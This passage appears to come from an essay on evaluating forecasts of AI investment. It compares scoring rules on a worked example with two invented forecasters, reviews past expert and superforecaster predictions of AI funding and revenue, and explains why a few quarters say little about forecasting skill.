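Two invented forecasters used lognormal distributions to predict KPMG's total for the third quarter of 2026, which turned out to be $170.9 billion. Forecaster A expected few large rounds and gave a median of $130 billion, with 10th and 90th percentiles of $94 billion and $179 billion. Forecaster B allowed for another very large round and gave a median of $215 billion, with 10th and 90th percentiles of $146 billion and $316 billion. The quantile loss is the sum of the penalties for the three percentiles. The last two columns show what the scores would have been if the total had matched the first quarter's $330.9 billion.

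| Score (lower is better) | A, 170.9 | B, 170.9 | A, 330.9 | B, 330.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile loss ($ billion) | 29 | 39 | 261 | 90 |
| CRPS ($ billion) | 24.6 | 27.6 | 178 | 76 |
| Quantile loss, log scale | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| CRPS, log scale | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Logarithmic score | 5.27 | 5.15 | 12.32 | 6.55 |

For the actual outcome, A scores better than B in dollars but worse on a log scale. A's median was $41 billion too low and B's was $44 billion too high. In relative terms, the outcome was 31% above A's median, while B's median was only 26% above the outcome. B has the better logarithmic score on either scale. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that changing the scale alters both forecasters' logarithmic scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but it can reverse a ranking by CRPS.

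Each scale suits a different purpose. The CRPS usually grows with the size of the quantity, so a dollar average over several quarters mostly reflects the quarters with the most investment. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* argues that transforming forecasts and outcomes before scoring can correct this. A chip supplier whose losses are proportional to the dollar error may still prefer to score in dollars. The contest organizer should choose the scale before the outcome is known, because choosing it afterwards would let them pick the winner.

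With the larger outcome, B wins on every measure. A's quantile loss and CRPS grow by a roughly constant amount for each extra billion dollars of outcome, while its logarithmic score depends on how thin its tail was. If A had used a bell curve with the same 10th and 90th percentiles, its CRPS would have been $176 billion, almost unchanged, but its logarithmic score would have risen from 12.3 to 21.6. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for checking whether a tail is too thin.

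*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of extremes. Forecasters should therefore be judged on every quarter, even though quarters with a record round matter most. Someone who forecast $330 billion every quarter would have looked very accurate in the first quarter of 2026, but would have been about $103 billion too high in the second and $159 billion too high in the third. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome causes the same problem.

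A safer method applies a weight inside the CRPS integral, for example by counting only values of x above $200 billion. Every quarter still gets a score, including the calm ones, but only the upper part of the forecast affects the score. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar approach for single-number forecasts.

### How forecasters have done on AI money

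LEAP's median expert predicted private AI investment of $200 billion in 2027 and $260 billion in 2030. The median member of the public predicted $160 billion and $183 billion. Murphy and colleagues published these answers in November 2025, months after OpenAI had announced its $40 billion round. The 2025 total was roughly $290 billion in the question's 2021 dollars, above the median expert's forecasts for both years. Without OpenAI's round, it would have been about $255 billion. Stanford HAI counted 28 AI investments above $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

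The panel hasn't been proved wrong yet, because the 2027 figure probably won't appear until spring 2028. Investment in 2027 would have to be almost a third below its 2025 level to match the expert median. One panellist with a low forecast expected leading companies to raise less private capital as they matured, merged or found other sources of money. Anthropic and xAI have since left the private market in those ways.

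The survey's format also made very large totals hard to express. Panellists gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the researchers turned these into full distributions by fitting beta or gamma curves, neither of which has a heavy tail. The combined forecast therefore probably understates the chance of a year like 2025 or 2026.

Revenue forecasts have a longer record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026,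 when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Not every miss was in the same direction. Todd's median forecast for revenue from leading AI developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may be too high. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Revenue is easier to forecast than funding because it comes from many customers and no single payment can double it.

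The panel question closest to compute spending is about physical capacity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 92 gigawatts of hyperscale data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. It is too early to score that forecast. Analysts' capex forecasts for 2026 were too low, as the guidance figures showed.

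### Why a few quarters say little about skill

These underestimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all of them come from the same boom. Forecasters who were just optimistic about AI would have beaten more careful ones on revenue, funding and capex, but those successes would be closer to one correct guess than to three.

The same problem affects scores from successive quarters. In the example, A's CRPS was $3 billion better than B's in the calm quarter, but would have been $102 billion worse in a quarter like the first. A would need about 34 calm quarters, more than eight years, to make up that difference. Over any shorter period, the ranking would depend on whether a giant round had happened, and a single round can happen or not for reasons neither forecaster could have known.

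Suppose one forecaster gives a giant round a 13% chance each quarter, another gives it 5%, and the true chance is 13%. There is a 33% chance of no such round in eight quarters, and the second forecaster would then score better. With logarithmic scoring, the evidence would take about 63 quarters on average, almost 16 years, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. By then the market would have changed too much for the comparison to be meaningful.

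Contests with many questions can also fail to show which forecasters are better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but results varied so much between questions that the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

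Forecasting deal by deal helps because it produces more scores per quarter. Ordinary deals, the number of billion-dollar rounds and each named issuer's chance of raising money can all be scored separately. Ordinary deals give the clearest test of method, since no single round dominates them. The named issuers add three yes-or-no forecasts each quarter, though a slump would affect all three at once. A good record on these parts makes a forecaster's odds on a giant round more credible, but it can't confirm them.
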